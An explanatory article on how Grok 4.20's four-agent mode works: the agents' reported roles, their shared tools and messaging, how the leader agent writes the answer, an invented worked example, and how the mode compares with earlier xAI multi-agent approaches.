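# Grok 4.20's four-agent design for answering queries

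## What is Grok 4.20, and what does its four-agent mode do?

Grok 4.20 is a large language model from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. xAI released it in February 2026 as a beta, or public test version. The model runs the company's chatbot, Grok, which people use on grok.com, in phone apps and on the social network X. Grok 4.20 can answer with one running copy of the model, as chatbots usually do, but its best-known feature is a mode in which four copies work on the same question in parallel. The copies are named Grok, Harper, Benjamin and Lucas, and the one named Grok writes the single answer the user gets.

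The company has changed its name twice since the release. It was trading as SpaceXAI by July, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch of a later model. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that Musk announced the change to SpaceXSI on 4 October.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question one piece, or token, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so a million tokens come to roughly 750,000 words. Companies measure a model's work in tokens and charge accordingly. At launch, Grok 4.20 cost developers $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. The price of the multi-agent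 version has since fallen to $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output on prompts under 200,000 tokens, according to xAI's product page, *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta*.

xAI trained Grok 4.20 in three stages, according to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests. Pre-training used public data, data from other companies and data that xAI generated itself. The second stage, which xAI calls mid-training, aimed at particular knowledge and abilities. In the last stage, the model learned from example answers and then from rewards for good ones. People supplied some of the reward signals, and machines supplied the rest.

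A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its working before it answers. It may try one approach, check the result and start again. This working consists of tokens like any other text, so it takes time and money to generate. It counts towards test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a request rather than to train the model. Running several copies of a model at once also uses more test-time compute, but it adds parallel lines of work instead of making one longer. Grok 4.20's four-agent mode does both, since each agent also reasons.

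On its own, a language model can only produce text. To look something up, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. A copy of Grok 4.20's instructions archived by elifuzz (2026) lists eleven tools. The web search tool takes a query and a number of results, ten by default and thirty at most. Another tool runs Python code, so the model can calculate a figure it might otherwise guess. Four search or fetch posts and accounts on X, and two are only for team members to message and wait for one another.

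Those instructions are the system prompt, the text that a company puts before the user's message and that the user does not normally see. Much of Grok 4.20's prompt covers the model's manner and limits. For example, it tells the model to acknowledge uncertainty and to push back when a user corrects it on a fact it is confident about. The opening lines tell the model that it is Grok, that it has teammates, and that it will write the final answer for all of them.

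People in the field use the word "agent" loosely, but in Grok 4.20 an agent is one running copy of the language model that can reason, use tools and exchange messages with other copies. xAI's developer guide, *Multi Agent*, calls the agent that writes the final answer the leader agent and the others sub-agents.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date given without any hedge. AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model that lacks the correct answer makes one up instead of declining to answer, as The Decoder explains. A model with limited knowledge can therefore score well if it declines often enough. Other tests measure how much of a model's output is false, whether or not it had the chance to decline. The two rates are not comparable, which matters because much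 of the interest in the four-agent mode comes from claims that it hallucinates less.

### One question, four agents, one answer

When a user submitted a question in the February beta, several agents started at once "to discuss and collaborate on your query", in the words of xAI's guide. Each agent could reason about the question, run its own searches and send messages to the others. The leader agent then drew on the discussion to write one reply. While the agents worked, the user could watch a live display of each agent's progress and notes, according to a guide by the software vendor Verdent.

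By default, developers who connect their own software to the model receive only the leader's tool calls and final answer. They can request the sub-agents' reasoning, searches and outputs so that later questions in the same conversation can build on them, but these arrive encrypted. xAI says it omits this material by default to keep the response "clean and focused". Outside researchers who test the agents this way can therefore grade the final answers but can't read the discussion that led to them.

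The names of the four agents come from copies of the system prompt. A page titled *Grok 4.2*, on the documentation site Mintlify, has the fullest version of the key sentence, which describes Grok as "collaborating with Harper, Benjamin, Lucas". The page carelessly puts the release in 2025, but its wording agrees with the copy from elifuzz, except that the elifuzz copy has a placeholder instead of the names. This close agreement is fairly good evidence that the text is genuine, though the two copies could share an origin.

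### Who had access, and did the team run every time?

The clearest statement of who could use the mode is a post by the official Grok account on X from 19 March 2026, a month after the beta began. It announced that Grok 4.20 was available worldwide to subscribers of SuperGrok, the paid plan for the chatbot, and of Premium+, a higher paid tier of X. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026) reproduces the post. In the April system card, xAI wrote more broadly that the model was "publicly available" through its web and mobile apps. That sentence does not mention subscriptions, and it is weak evidence that free users had the four agents.

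Sources disagree on whether the four-agent mode was optional. AI Tool Briefing's *Grok 4.20 Review* (2026) says that four agents run on "every single query" and that users can't opt out. xAI's own material suggests otherwise. In a post on 19 March, the company invited people to "switch to Grok 4.20" when one brain isn't enough. The system card describes single-agent and multi-agent deployments, and developers have to request the multi-agent version by name.

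The reviewer's account is wrong about the Grok chatbot in general, because people who had selected another Grok model did not get this team, but it may well be right about Grok 4.20. The first sentence of the archived February prompt introduces the team, and nothing in the prompt covers Grok working alone. The developer version is similar in that any request to the multi-agent model starts at least four agents, however simple the question. xAI's own example uses four agents to explain the differences between TCP and UDP, two standard internet protocols, although one model could answer this textbook question.

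It is unclear whether the consumer app ever sent easy questions to a single agent after a user had picked Grok 4.20. The system card shows that the model can run with a single agent, but xAI does not explain there when the app does this.

### Releases, versions and names

The consumer beta began on 17 February 2026, which is also the date on elifuzz's copy of the prompt. Versions for developers followed in March through xAI's API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. xAI's *Release Notes* record under that month that Grok 4.20 and its multi-agent version "are live", without giving a day. Vercel, a cloud company that offers access to many firms' models, dates the multi-agent release to 9 March, which matches the "0309" at the end of the model's official name. An alternative name for the same model contains the words "experimental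 beta" and ends in "0304", so xAI probably had a trial version ready on 4 March. Oracle added the models to its own cloud service on 24 March, according to its documentation (2026). The system card is dated 7 April, seven weeks after consumers first got the model.

Developers could choose among three versions. The non-reasoning version is fast and answers directly. The reasoning version works through a problem at length before answering, and Vercel recommends it for complex problems. The multi-agent version runs the team of agents, while the other two each use one agent.

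Developers can run the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 with either four agents or sixteen. They choose the number with a control named "reasoning effort", which in many reasoning models usually sets how much working the model does before it answers. In Grok 4.20's multi-agent version, "low" and "medium" give four agents, while "high" and "extra high" give sixteen. xAI suggests four for quick research and focused questions, and sixteen for deep research on topics with many sides.

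"Grok 4.2" and "Grok 4.20" are the same model. xAI uses "Grok 4.20" in the title of its system card and "Grok 4.2" in the results tables, where "Grok 4.2 SA" stands for single-agent mode and "Grok 4.2 MA" for multi-agent mode. xAI does not specify how these labels map onto the three developer versions, but "Grok 4.2 SA" is presumably the reasoning version, given how much the company stresses the model's reasoning.

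xAI followed Grok 4.20 with Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. Its developer guide still lists Grok 4.20's multi-agent version as the only model that supports the multi-agent feature, and still labels the feature a beta whose interface may change.

### What xAI has published about the design

BestHub's *Grok 4.20 Returns* describes a quiet release without an official blog post. BestHub is a weak source, but xAI's release notes are consistent with its account. They link to announcements on the company's news site for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, but only to the guide for the multi-agent version for Grok 4.20.

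That guide is the main official description of how the team works. According to the guide, several agents start on each request and a leader agent combines their findings. The team has four or sixteen members, and customers pay for the tokens and tool calls of every agent. Among other restrictions, developers cannot cap the length of the output in the usual way or give the team their own functions to call. xAI's product page for the same model, however, advertises function calling. This probably means the built-in tools and the remote tool servers that the guide does allow.

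Most of the test results in the system card are for a single agent, since xAI ran its tests in single-agent mode unless the card notes otherwise. Six results are for the four-agent team. Three cover refusing harmful requests, two cover sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and one covers how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. None of the six is a count of hallucinations. The card also has no team results for its tests of dishonesty, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, or dangerous knowledge.

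xAI has not published a technical paper on how it trained the team. The system card gives three sentences to the model's training in general, and most of its further remarks on training concern safety, such as teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. None of these passages mentions training several agents to work together. This leaves a basic question open. xAI may have trained copies of the model together, rewarding them for the quality of the answer they reached as a group, so that they learned when to consult a teammate and whom to believe. Or it may have taken a model that it had trained to work alone and given it teammates through the system prompt and a tool for sending messages. Everything the company has published is compatible with either. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the results would carry over to other models, since any developer can copy a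 prompt and a messaging tool, and very few could repeat the training.

xAI warns in the guide that a request to the team "may use significantly more tokens" than one to a single agent, but it gives no typical figure. It also gives no rule for what the leader should do when the sub-agents disagree, and the guide does not name Harper, Benjamin or Lucas. Verdent found no official specification that names or defines the agents, and advises readers to treat their names and roles as user observations that xAI has not confirmed.

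## Do the four agents have different jobs?

Most descriptions of Grok 4.20 give each agent a speciality. Grok coordinates the team, Harper researches and checks facts, Benjamin handles logic, mathematics and code, and Lucas supplies creative ideas or objections. Only Grok's role as leader has clear support from xAI. The other three roles come from users and commentators, who don't fully agree with one another, and the archived system prompt from February conflicts with parts of their account. The agents may still specialise in some looser way, as xAI's own language suggests.

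### Where the reported roles come from

The usual list of the agents' jobs was circulating within three days of the beta's release. On 20 February, Mordi, a writer for the website AIgazine, wrote that Grok coordinates, Harper handles research and real-time facts, Benjamin handles logic and code, and Lucas handles creative output. Mordi credited the list to an X account called tetsuo but did not report where tetsuo had learned it.

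A different list had appeared by 19 February in OKX's *Grok 4.20 How It Works*, a copy of an X post on the cryptocurrency exchange's website. It covers the sixteen agents of the larger "Heavy" version. In this list, Harper writes stories, Benjamin analyses finance and economics, Lucas writes code, and an agent called Charlotte handles mathematics and logic. The poster had been testing the system for a few hours and was "still studying the details". xAI could have given the same names different jobs in the larger team, but it seems more likely that at least one of the lists is wrong. Either list could even have come from Grok itself, since a chatbot asked how its own team works will usually give a fluent answer whether or not it has any information on the subject.

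Other accounts closer to tetsuo's version include a 20 February blog post titled *Grok 4.20* (2026), the Verdent guide (Hanks's *Grok 4.20*) and The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Grok 4.20 beta introduces customizable personal AI agent teams* (2026).

| Source | Harper | Benjamin | Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKX (sixteen-agent version) | Creative writing | Data, finance and economics | Coding |
| Mordi | Research and real-time facts | Logic and code | Creative output |
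| *Grok 4.20* (blog post) | Real-time research | Mathematics and logic | Contrarian |
| Hanks | Research, with live data from X | Logic, mathematics and code | Challenging the others' conclusions |
| The Bitcoin Street Journal | Research | Logic and computation | Creative problem-solving |

Even accounts that broadly agree describe Lucas's job differently. Hanks noticed this and found descriptions including "creative synthesis", "divergent thinking" and "output optimization". An agent that looks for flaws in its teammates' conclusions might well catch errors, but one that polishes the prose probably wouldn't. Hanks settles on describing Lucas as the contrarian, and treats the disagreement Lucas creates as the way the team reduces hallucinations. Nothing xAI has published about the design supports giving Lucas that role.

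None of these accounts cites a post by Musk or an xAI employee for the list of roles. The official announcement of 19 March, which LatestLY reproduces, says that "four independent agents" analyse a question and debate, but does not give them separate jobs. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026) quotes two of Musk's posts from that month, but they are about the model's humour and speed. Hanks attributes to xAI the phrase "mathematical proof-level precision", describing how Benjamin works, but gives no source and warns elsewhere that xAI has not confirmed the roles. In June, Tech Jack Solutions' *Grok's Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026) still cited "independent technical coverage" for its description of the team.

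Users may have inferred the roles from the app's live display of each agent's notes. Someone who saw Harper search the web on several questions could reasonably have concluded that Harper was the researcher. But a few questions aren't enough to show that the job was permanent, since Harper might have done the searching by chance or because that division of labour suited those questions.

Once the roles were familiar, commentators began using them to explain Grok 4.20's results. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili used an early version of Grok 4.20 to find an explicit formula for a Bellman function, a problem on which he and a student had already published a partial result. The blog post credits Benjamin with the formula, and Hanks calls it a "practical validation" of Benjamin's design. Neither gives evidence of which agent found the formula, or that four agents were running. The result therefore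 doesn't support the claim that the team includes a specialist mathematician, though it is evidence that Grok 4.20 could do some research mathematics.

### The same prompt and the same tools

In *Grok 4.2*, the archived copy of the prompt that also names the team, xAI tells Grok that the other agents "are given the same prompt and tools as you are".

If this is accurate, the agents do not differ in what they can look up or calculate. Hanks says Harper has a direct connection to the full stream of posts on X, about 68 million a day in English, and the blog post describes four roles with "different tool access". But according to the prompt, Lucas can search X as easily as Harper, and Harper can run the same Python calculations as Benjamin. The blogger also credits Harper's access to X for Grok 4.20's profit in Alpha Arena, a trading competition between AI models. Access to X may well have helped,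 but if the agents share tools, any of them could have used it.

The prompt also doesn't describe the agents' roles; it gives the leader its three teammates' names but not their strengths. A leader that had to send factual questions to Harper and calculations to Benjamin would need to know which agent did what, and its instructions would be the obvious place to explain this.

Still, the sentence cannot be literally true, because the prompt's opening lines address Grok as the team leader. If all four agents received this text, all four would be told to lead. The archived text must therefore be Grok's version only, with at least a different opening for Harper, Benjamin and Lucas. Their openings might just change the name and say that Grok is in charge, or they might also describe each agent's job. xAI could still fairly call these "the same prompt" if the long list of rules and tools that follows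 is identical.

xAI does not appear to have published an official copy of the sub-agents' prompts, which would show whether the agents have different jobs. The company has a public collection of prompts, grok-prompts, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The SpaceXAI page there lists the collection's last update as 18 November 2025, three months before the beta, although the company was updating some of its other collections as late as September 2026.

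The lack of a Grok 4.20 prompt in this collection is weak evidence about the agents' roles, because the collection was incomplete even before the release. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the history of xAI's published prompts was missing a line that the company had blamed for antisemitic replies from Grok. xAI updated the collection by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the process.

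### How xAI describes specialisation

The clearest official evidence that the agents specialise is in xAI's developer guide. It says that agents "specialize in particular aspects of the research", and gives searching the web, analysing data and synthesising findings as examples. These match the reported jobs of Harper, Benjamin and Grok fairly well, but none matches Lucas's.

The wording does not make clear whether each agent has a permanent job, such as searching the web, or can change jobs from one question to the next. Other parts of the guide fit the second possibility better. The same description covers teams of four and sixteen, and three kinds of work are too few to give sixteen agents separate permanent jobs. Developers can also run the team without any search tools, which would leave a permanent researcher unable to search. The guide's explanation of how the feature works describes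 each agent as contributing "its own perspective, reasoning, and findings", and mentions no role except the leader's.

The other official hint is an aside in xAI's system card about MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. xAI ran MASK on Grok 4.20, but the card gives no result for the four-agent team because MASK has to replace the system prompt, which would "interfere with each subagent's instructions".

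This confirms that the sub-agents have instructions and that the team depends on them, but not that the instructions differ between agents. The phrase could equally refer to three separate job descriptions or to three copies of one text explaining who leads the team and how to send messages. Losing that shared text would disrupt the team even if no agent had a speciality.

### Four explanations that fit the evidence

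The agents may have learned their roles in training. Copies of the same model can behave differently when their prompts contain different names, if training has attached different habits to those names. If xAI trained the four agents as a team, the copy called Harper might have learned to search first and the copy called Benjamin to calculate, without written instructions to do so. This would explain how the agents could specialise despite sharing a prompt. However, xAI has never mentioned such training.

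The roles could instead be written into the parts of the sub-agents' prompts that are missing from the archive, which would fit the system card's reference to each sub-agent's instructions. But it would be odd for xAI to describe Harper's job in Harper's prompt and not in the leader's. The leader would then have to infer the job from the other agents' messages or learn it in training.

A simpler explanation is that the agents decide how to divide the work for each question, using the tool that lets them message one another. For a comparison of electric car makers, Grok might ask Harper to look up sales and Benjamin to examine battery technology, then swap their jobs on the next question. This is consistent with how xAI advises developers to prompt the agents. It recommends telling them "exactly what dimensions to cover" and does not mention assigning work by name.

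It is also possible that the names are mainly presentation, and that all four agents attempt the whole question and then compare results. Their work would still vary, because language models normally choose among likely next tokens partly at random. Even if the names didn't reflect expertise, they would let the agents address one another and help the user follow the display. The phrase "four independent agents" in the March announcement is weak evidence for this, because it is advertising copy.

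Of these, division by message fits the published evidence best. It is consistent with a shared prompt, a leader whose instructions list no specialities, and a guide that describes agents specialising in parts of the research. It doesn't require hidden text or special training, although either could also be present. The evidence is thin, and a single published sub-agent prompt could overturn this judgement.

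Records of the agents' work on a few hundred varied questions would narrow the possibilities. If Harper searched far more often than Lucas overall, Harper was probably trained or instructed to do so. If the two searched equally often overall but very unevenly on individual questions, they were probably dividing the work as they went. xAI could check this by blocking messages between the agents, which should make the division disappear. If all four did much the same work on every question, there would be little or no difference between their jobs.

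xAI could test whether any differences in the agents' behavior come from training or from written instructions by swapping two agents' names and changing nothing else in their prompts. Habits learned in training should move with the names, while behavior that comes from a written job description should stay with the prompt that contains it.

Outsiders can do only part of this. Developers cannot count each agent's searches because they receive the sub-agents' work in encrypted form. Users of the consumer app could attempt a rough count from the live display if it showed enough detail, but none of the accounts in the table mentions one.

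### Could users define their own agents?

Users gained some control over agents' roles two weeks after the beta began. TestingCatalog's *xAI prepares Skills support for Grok to rival Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) dates the launch of Custom Agents to 4 March. The feature let users set up to four agents, each with its own instructions. Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories and a weak source on AI, adds that Musk announced the feature on 8 March and that each agent could have its own personality and area of focus. It also reports that xAI cut the limit on custom instructions from 12,000 characters to 4,000.

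It is unclear whether these custom agents replaced Harper, Benjamin and Lucas or existed separately. The Bitcoin Street Journal describes users customising up to four "core agents" that work together, which suggests that a user could rewrite the standard team's jobs. BlitzMetrics' *Grok Bot Is a Roster, Not Four Experts*, a marketing company's guide from August, calls the custom agents "the old named personas" and treats them as a feature of ordinary chat, distinct from several agents working on one reply. The first source is a very short summary, and the second is a guide to another product that mentions the earlier feature only in passing.

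If custom agents did work as a team, xAI's software has been able to give each member separate instructions since at least March. xAI could then, technically, have easily written roles for the standard agents, but that wouldn't show that it had.

Developers have less control, since xAI's guide describes no setting for naming an agent or giving it a job. They can still ask for particular topics, sources or points of view in the request, and leave the agents to divide the work.

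The company took explicit specialisation further with Grok Bot, which it announced on 11 August. A Bot is an assistant that keeps its name and memory from one task to the next, whereas Grok 4.20's team assembles to answer a question. SpaceXAI describes its own staff running several Bots under a "chief of staff", with specialists in areas such as expenses, recruiting and bug fixes. Owners assign the Bots their different jobs. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, they can also choose each Bot's name, picture and label, and set lasting rules for it in chat.

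### Does giving a model a role make it more accurate?

Even if xAI does tell Benjamin to act as a mathematician, that instruction alone may not make Benjamin better at mathematics. Researchers have tested such instructions, called persona prompts, by asking a model the same questions with and without them.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 personas, including occupations and social relationships, on models from four families, using 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona did not generally improve accuracy over a prompt without one. Picking the best persona for each question after the fact raised the score considerably, partly because some of 162 attempts will be right by luck. Methods for predicting the best persona in advance often did no better than choosing at random. A leader agent that tried to pick the right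 expert for each question could have the same problem.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton Generative AI Labs, reached a similar conclusion with harder questions. It tested six models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests covering subjects such as science, engineering and law. It compared a prompt without a persona with prompts that cast the model as an expert in the right subject, an expert in the wrong subject, or someone with little knowledge, such as a toddler. Matching the expert to the subject made no significant difference for any model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. Experts in the wrong subject sometimes did worse than the plain prompt, and the low-knowledge personas often reduced accuracy.

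These experiments are evidence against the idea that a job title gives an agent extra expertise. They don't rule out a benefit from dividing the work, because each model answered alone. On a research question, telling one agent to check the original documents and another to look for contrary evidence could lead them to find different things, even if neither becomes more knowledgeable. Different instructions might also make copies of one model less likely to repeat the same mistake. xAI could test for these benefits by comparing a team with assigned roles to a team of the same size with identical instructions, using the same questions and tools.

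## How do the agents exchange findings and settle on an answer?

The agents send one another written messages while they work, and the leader agent, Grok, then writes the answer. xAI has not described a vote, a fixed number of rounds or any requirement that the agents agree. It has published very little about how Grok chooses between conflicting findings.

Most of the detail comes from the definitions of two tools, chatroom_send and wait, in the archived February prompt. That prompt is for the consumer app, whereas xAI's developer guide covers the API. The app and the API probably work similarly, since in both a leader draws on the sub-agents' findings. The time limits could differ, though, and xAI may have changed the app's prompt since February.

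### What each agent can do at the start

All the agents start at once. Each probably sees the user's whole question rather than a fragment from the leader, since xAI's guide describes each as contributing its own reasoning. Each agent also has its own context (the text from which the model continues), which contains its instructions, the question, its working so far and its tool results.

In the app, any agent can search the web and X, open web pages and run Python, and can make several of these calls at the same time. When an agent opens a page, it receives only a summary, which a language model writes based on the agent's instructions. An agent that asks only for a price may therefore never learn how old the price is. A keyword search of X returns three posts by default and ten at most. The Python tool has no internet access except to one financial data service, so an agent that needs a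 current figure for a calculation must usually find it first and copy it into the code.

Developers have to turn on the search and code tools in each request. Otherwise, the agents can only discuss what the model learned in training.

### Sending a message

To use chatroom_send, an agent writes a message and names the recipients. It can write to one teammate, to several, or to "All".

If the recipient is reasoning when a message arrives, the software inserts the message into its context in the same form as the result of a tool call. If the recipient is in the middle of a tool call, such as a web search, the software adds the message to the end of the tool's results. The recipient doesn't have to check an inbox and can't put off receiving the message, but it can ignore it.

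In Grok 4.20, an agent can read a teammate's conclusion before reaching its own. In the usual form of multi-agent debate, a research method, several copies of a model each finish an answer before reading the others' answers and revising their own. Sharing conclusions earlier can save time, because when one agent finds the right report, the other three may not need to search for it. It can also spread a mistake early, because an agent that receives a wrong figure halfway through its own search may stop looking. xAI advertised "four independent agents" in a March post that LatestLY reproduces. That description is probably accurate for the first few seconds of a request, but after that the agents' messages can influence one another's work.

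A message contains only what the sender chose to write. None of the tools in the archived prompt lets an agent open a teammate's search results or read its reasoning. If Lucas sends Grok a number without its source, Grok has to ask for the source or look up the number itself. xAI's software may also automatically give the leader a final report from each sub-agent. The guide refers to the sub-agents' "outputs" but doesn't explain what these are or whether the leader sees them in full.

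### Waiting for a slow teammate

The wait tool pauses an agent until a teammate's message arrives or a slow tool returns its result. The agent chooses how long to wait, up to 120 seconds per call and 200 seconds across all calls. The default is 10 seconds. *Grok 4.2*, the archived copy that names the team, gives the same two upper limits.

xAI describes the 200-second limit as "global", which could mean that it covers all of one agent's waits or all of the team's. The first reading seems more natural, since the limit appears in the description of a tool that each agent uses for itself. If the team does share the 200 seconds, four agents waiting at the same time would use them up in 50.

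Suppose Harper needs four minutes to read some long documents. Grok can't simply wait for Harper, because its 200 seconds of waiting time would run out 40 seconds too soon. But the limit applies only to waiting, so Grok can keep reasoning or searching for as long as xAI's other limits allow, and Harper's message will still reach it. If Grok runs out of both waiting time and useful work, it has little choice except to answer without Harper. The prompt has no instruction on whether Grok should mention in its answer that a teammate had not reported.

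The default wait of ten seconds is often too short for a teammate to run a search, open two pages and compare them. A leader that waited only once at this setting before answering could miss most of what its teammates would have found. xAI has not published how often this happens.

Findings can also arrive too late to be used. Grok must not call tools in its final response, where it can only add display elements such as images. Once it starts writing, it can't run another search or ask a teammate to confirm a number. The description of chatroom_send covers recipients that are reasoning or using a tool, but not a leader that is already writing the answer. A message sent then may well have no effect.

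### How the leader decides

xAI's instructions to Grok on this point are brief. Grok should collaborate with the team "so that you can submit the best possible answer", and it writes that answer on the team's behalf. The prompt does not tell Grok to ask each agent for a final view, count the views or show anyone a draft. None of the eleven tools collects votes or scores answers. The developer guide makes the leader responsible for "synthesizing the discussion" without explaining how, and xAI's system card does not cover the question at all.

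In his guide for Verdent, Hanks lists several ways the team might settle a disagreement: confidence scores, majority rule, the authority of the sources, or Grok's own reasoning. He notes that xAI has not published which it uses. Grok's own reasoning is the most likely, because the leader is a language model with its teammates' messages in its context, and the published design describes no separate mechanism for calculating a result. The other factors could still affect that reasoning. Grok may give more weight to an answer that three messages share, or to a message that sounds certain or cites a government website. But as far as the published design shows, Grok can choose one agent's answer over the others', or give an answer that no other agent suggested.

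The prompt's rule about when to push back against a correction covers users but not teammates. The closest substitute is the general instruction to acknowledge uncertainty, which should lead Grok to mention a conflict it can't resolve. That instruction would not help if Grok confidently chose the wrong side.

The agents may still vote on the answer. Grok could ask the others for their answers and count them, and xAI could have trained it to do this without saying so in the prompt. However, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Musk said the agents in Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's earlier multi-agent system, chose the best answer by "comparing notes" and not by majority vote.

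### The popular four-stage account

Press and blog coverage describes a more orderly process. Skila AI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent AI* (2026), published about two weeks after the release, divides it into task decomposition, parallel thinking, internal debate and synthesis. Hanks gives almost the same four stages. Skila AI also attributes a "think, debate, consensus, synthesize" workflow to xAI without citing a source. This workflow differs from the article's own stages because it leaves out decomposition and makes consensus a separate step. xAI doesn't use the phrase in its guide or its system card.

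xAI's guide supports the parts about parallel work and synthesis, but the evidence for decomposition is weaker. In Skila AI's example, a user asks about the economic effects of a decision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Grok splits the question up, sending one agent to find the announcement and market data, another to check the economics and a third to look for other interpretations. Grok could certainly do this by message, and the guide does describe agents that specialise in parts of the research. But the prompt does not tell Grok to divide the question before work begins. The sub-agents start when Grok does, with the same tools, and could be well into the question before any assignment reached them.

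Developers set the number of agents themselves, so another Skila AI claim, that Grok decides whether a question needs all four agents, is wrong for them. In the app, Grok could tell a teammate that it has nothing to do, but the archived prompt lists no tool for starting or stopping an agent.

The word "debate" comes from xAI's March post, and the messaging tool would let the agents argue, but the commentators add a procedure that xAI has not described. In Skila AI's version, the agents go through several rounds until they reach a consensus, and if they can't, Grok presents the different views to the user. The Neuron's *4 AIs walk into a bar*, a newsletter from around the time of the launch, also says that the agents "hand you the consensus". Hanks goes further, writing that only conclusions that survive the other agents' scrutiny reach the user.

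xAI's published instructions do not require any of this. Grok could find a fact itself, tell no one and put it in the answer. On an easy question, the agents might not exchange a single message. They may debate at length on harder questions, and perhaps they usually do, but only records of their messages could show how often.

The agents' searching and debating can overlap rather than happen in separate stages. Messages can arrive at any moment, so one agent may raise an objection while another is still searching, and the objection may prompt a new search. xAI's guide lists a similar ability, "refining results based on intermediate findings," among those of the team. The process is probably less structured than a formal debate.

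### An invented example

Suppose a user asks how much a new tram line will cost per resident, according to the latest estimate. The city, figures and messages in this example are invented, and the agents' jobs are arbitrary because the archived prompt assigns none.

Grok writes to the whole team: "Lucas and Benjamin, find the latest cost separately. Harper, find the population." Lucas opens the project's official page, asks for the total cost and gets a summary with the figure £600 million. Lucas then writes to everyone, "The official project page puts the cost at £600 million."

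Harper has just found that the city has 400,000 residents. When Lucas's message appears in Harper's context, Harper runs the division in Python and writes to Grok, "That comes to £1,500 per resident."

Meanwhile, Benjamin opens a local newspaper article. Its summary comes back with Lucas's message attached to the end, and the two figures conflict. According to the newspaper, the city council approved a new estimate of £840 million last month, which would make the cost £2,100 per resident. Benjamin tells everyone about the article and adds, "I'm looking for the council minutes to confirm this." Lucas searches again and replies that two transport websites also give £600 million.

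Grok now has to choose between an official page, two other websites and a finished calculation on one side and a single newspaper article on the other. It waits 60 seconds for Benjamin to find the right passage in the minutes, but they are long and the time runs out first. Grok reasons that an official page is more reliable than a newspaper and answers that the line will cost about £1,500 per resident.

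The newspaper was right. The official page was two years old, and the transport websites had copied their figure from it. Lucas had asked only for the total cost, so the summary left out the page's date. Harper's calculation was correct for the figure Lucas supplied, so checking the arithmetic again would not have revealed the problem. Three sources and two teammates supported the £600 million figure Grok received, but all of that support came from one outdated page.

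The Neuron suggests that the team helps because when one agent gets something wrong, another catches it before the user sees the answer. In this example, Benjamin catches the mistake and tells the whole team, but it still reaches the user because Grok makes the final choice. A majority vote would not have helped either, because only Benjamin supported the higher figure.

Grok could have reached the right answer with the same tools and messages. It still had 140 seconds of waiting time, enough for a 120-second call and a 20-second call. It could have opened both pages itself and checked their dates, or given the user both figures and explained that they conflicted. The messages contained enough information to show that its answer was doubtful, but a single copy of the model decided how to use that information.

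### What the user gets back

By default, a developer who sent this question through the API would receive the answer and a record of the leader's tool calls. The record might show that Grok had opened neither page, which would be a useful warning. It would not show the newspaper article, because Benjamin found it. In the archived prompt, Grok messages the team through a tool call like any other, but xAI's guide does not specify whether developers receive these calls.

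The sub-agents' encrypted work comes back only if the developer turns on a setting called use_encrypted_content. If the user then asked whether any source gave a different cost, the agents might be able to return to Benjamin's article without finding it again.

Developers can also see in the response how many tokens and tool calls xAI charges for across the whole team. A developer should be able to estimate how many tool calls the sub-agents made by subtracting the leader's calls from the total, but this wouldn't show which sub-agent made each call or what it found. While the team is working, the sample programs in a June copy of xAI's guide show only a rising count of reasoning tokens, and then they show the final answer.

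People who used Grok through its website could see more, because the site showed each agent's progress and notes live. The Neuron wrote that free accounts also had the live display, although xAI's March announcement mentioned only paying subscribers.

Neither The Neuron nor Hanks makes clear whether the display showed the agents' actual messages or short summaries of their work. Hanks adds that users could not see which agent had prevailed in a disagreement, or why. Someone watching the tram question might therefore have seen £840 million in Benjamin's notes and a different figure in the answer, but the display would probably not have shown why Grok chose the second figure.

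## How does it differ from Grok 4 Heavy and from later multi-agent systems?

xAI was running several copies of a model on one question a year before it released Grok 4.20. In its tests of Grok 3, in February 2025, the copies did not communicate and the most common answer won. The agents in Grok 4 Heavy, which came out that July, compared their work before giving an answer. Grok 4.20 let its agents exchange messages while they worked and made one of them responsible for the answer. The company has since released at least four newer models, and there is no good evidence that any of them has a fixed team.

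### Sixty-four attempts in Grok 3

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning version scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The company labelled this score "cons@64", short for "consensus at 64". The model attempts each problem 64 separate times, and the answer that appears most often counts as its final answer.

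This "consensus" is simply the most common answer, which doesn't need a majority. If 25 of the 64 attempts give 204, 20 give 210 and the other 19 are scattered, the final answer is 204. The method suits AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so software can easily check whether two answers match. Counting votes among 64 research reports would be much harder.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* describes the argument that soon followed over the score. An OpenAI employee pointed out that people were comparing Grok's results from 64 attempts per problem, 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, with the 86.6% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored at its high setting with one attempt. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini scored 82%, both below o3-mini.

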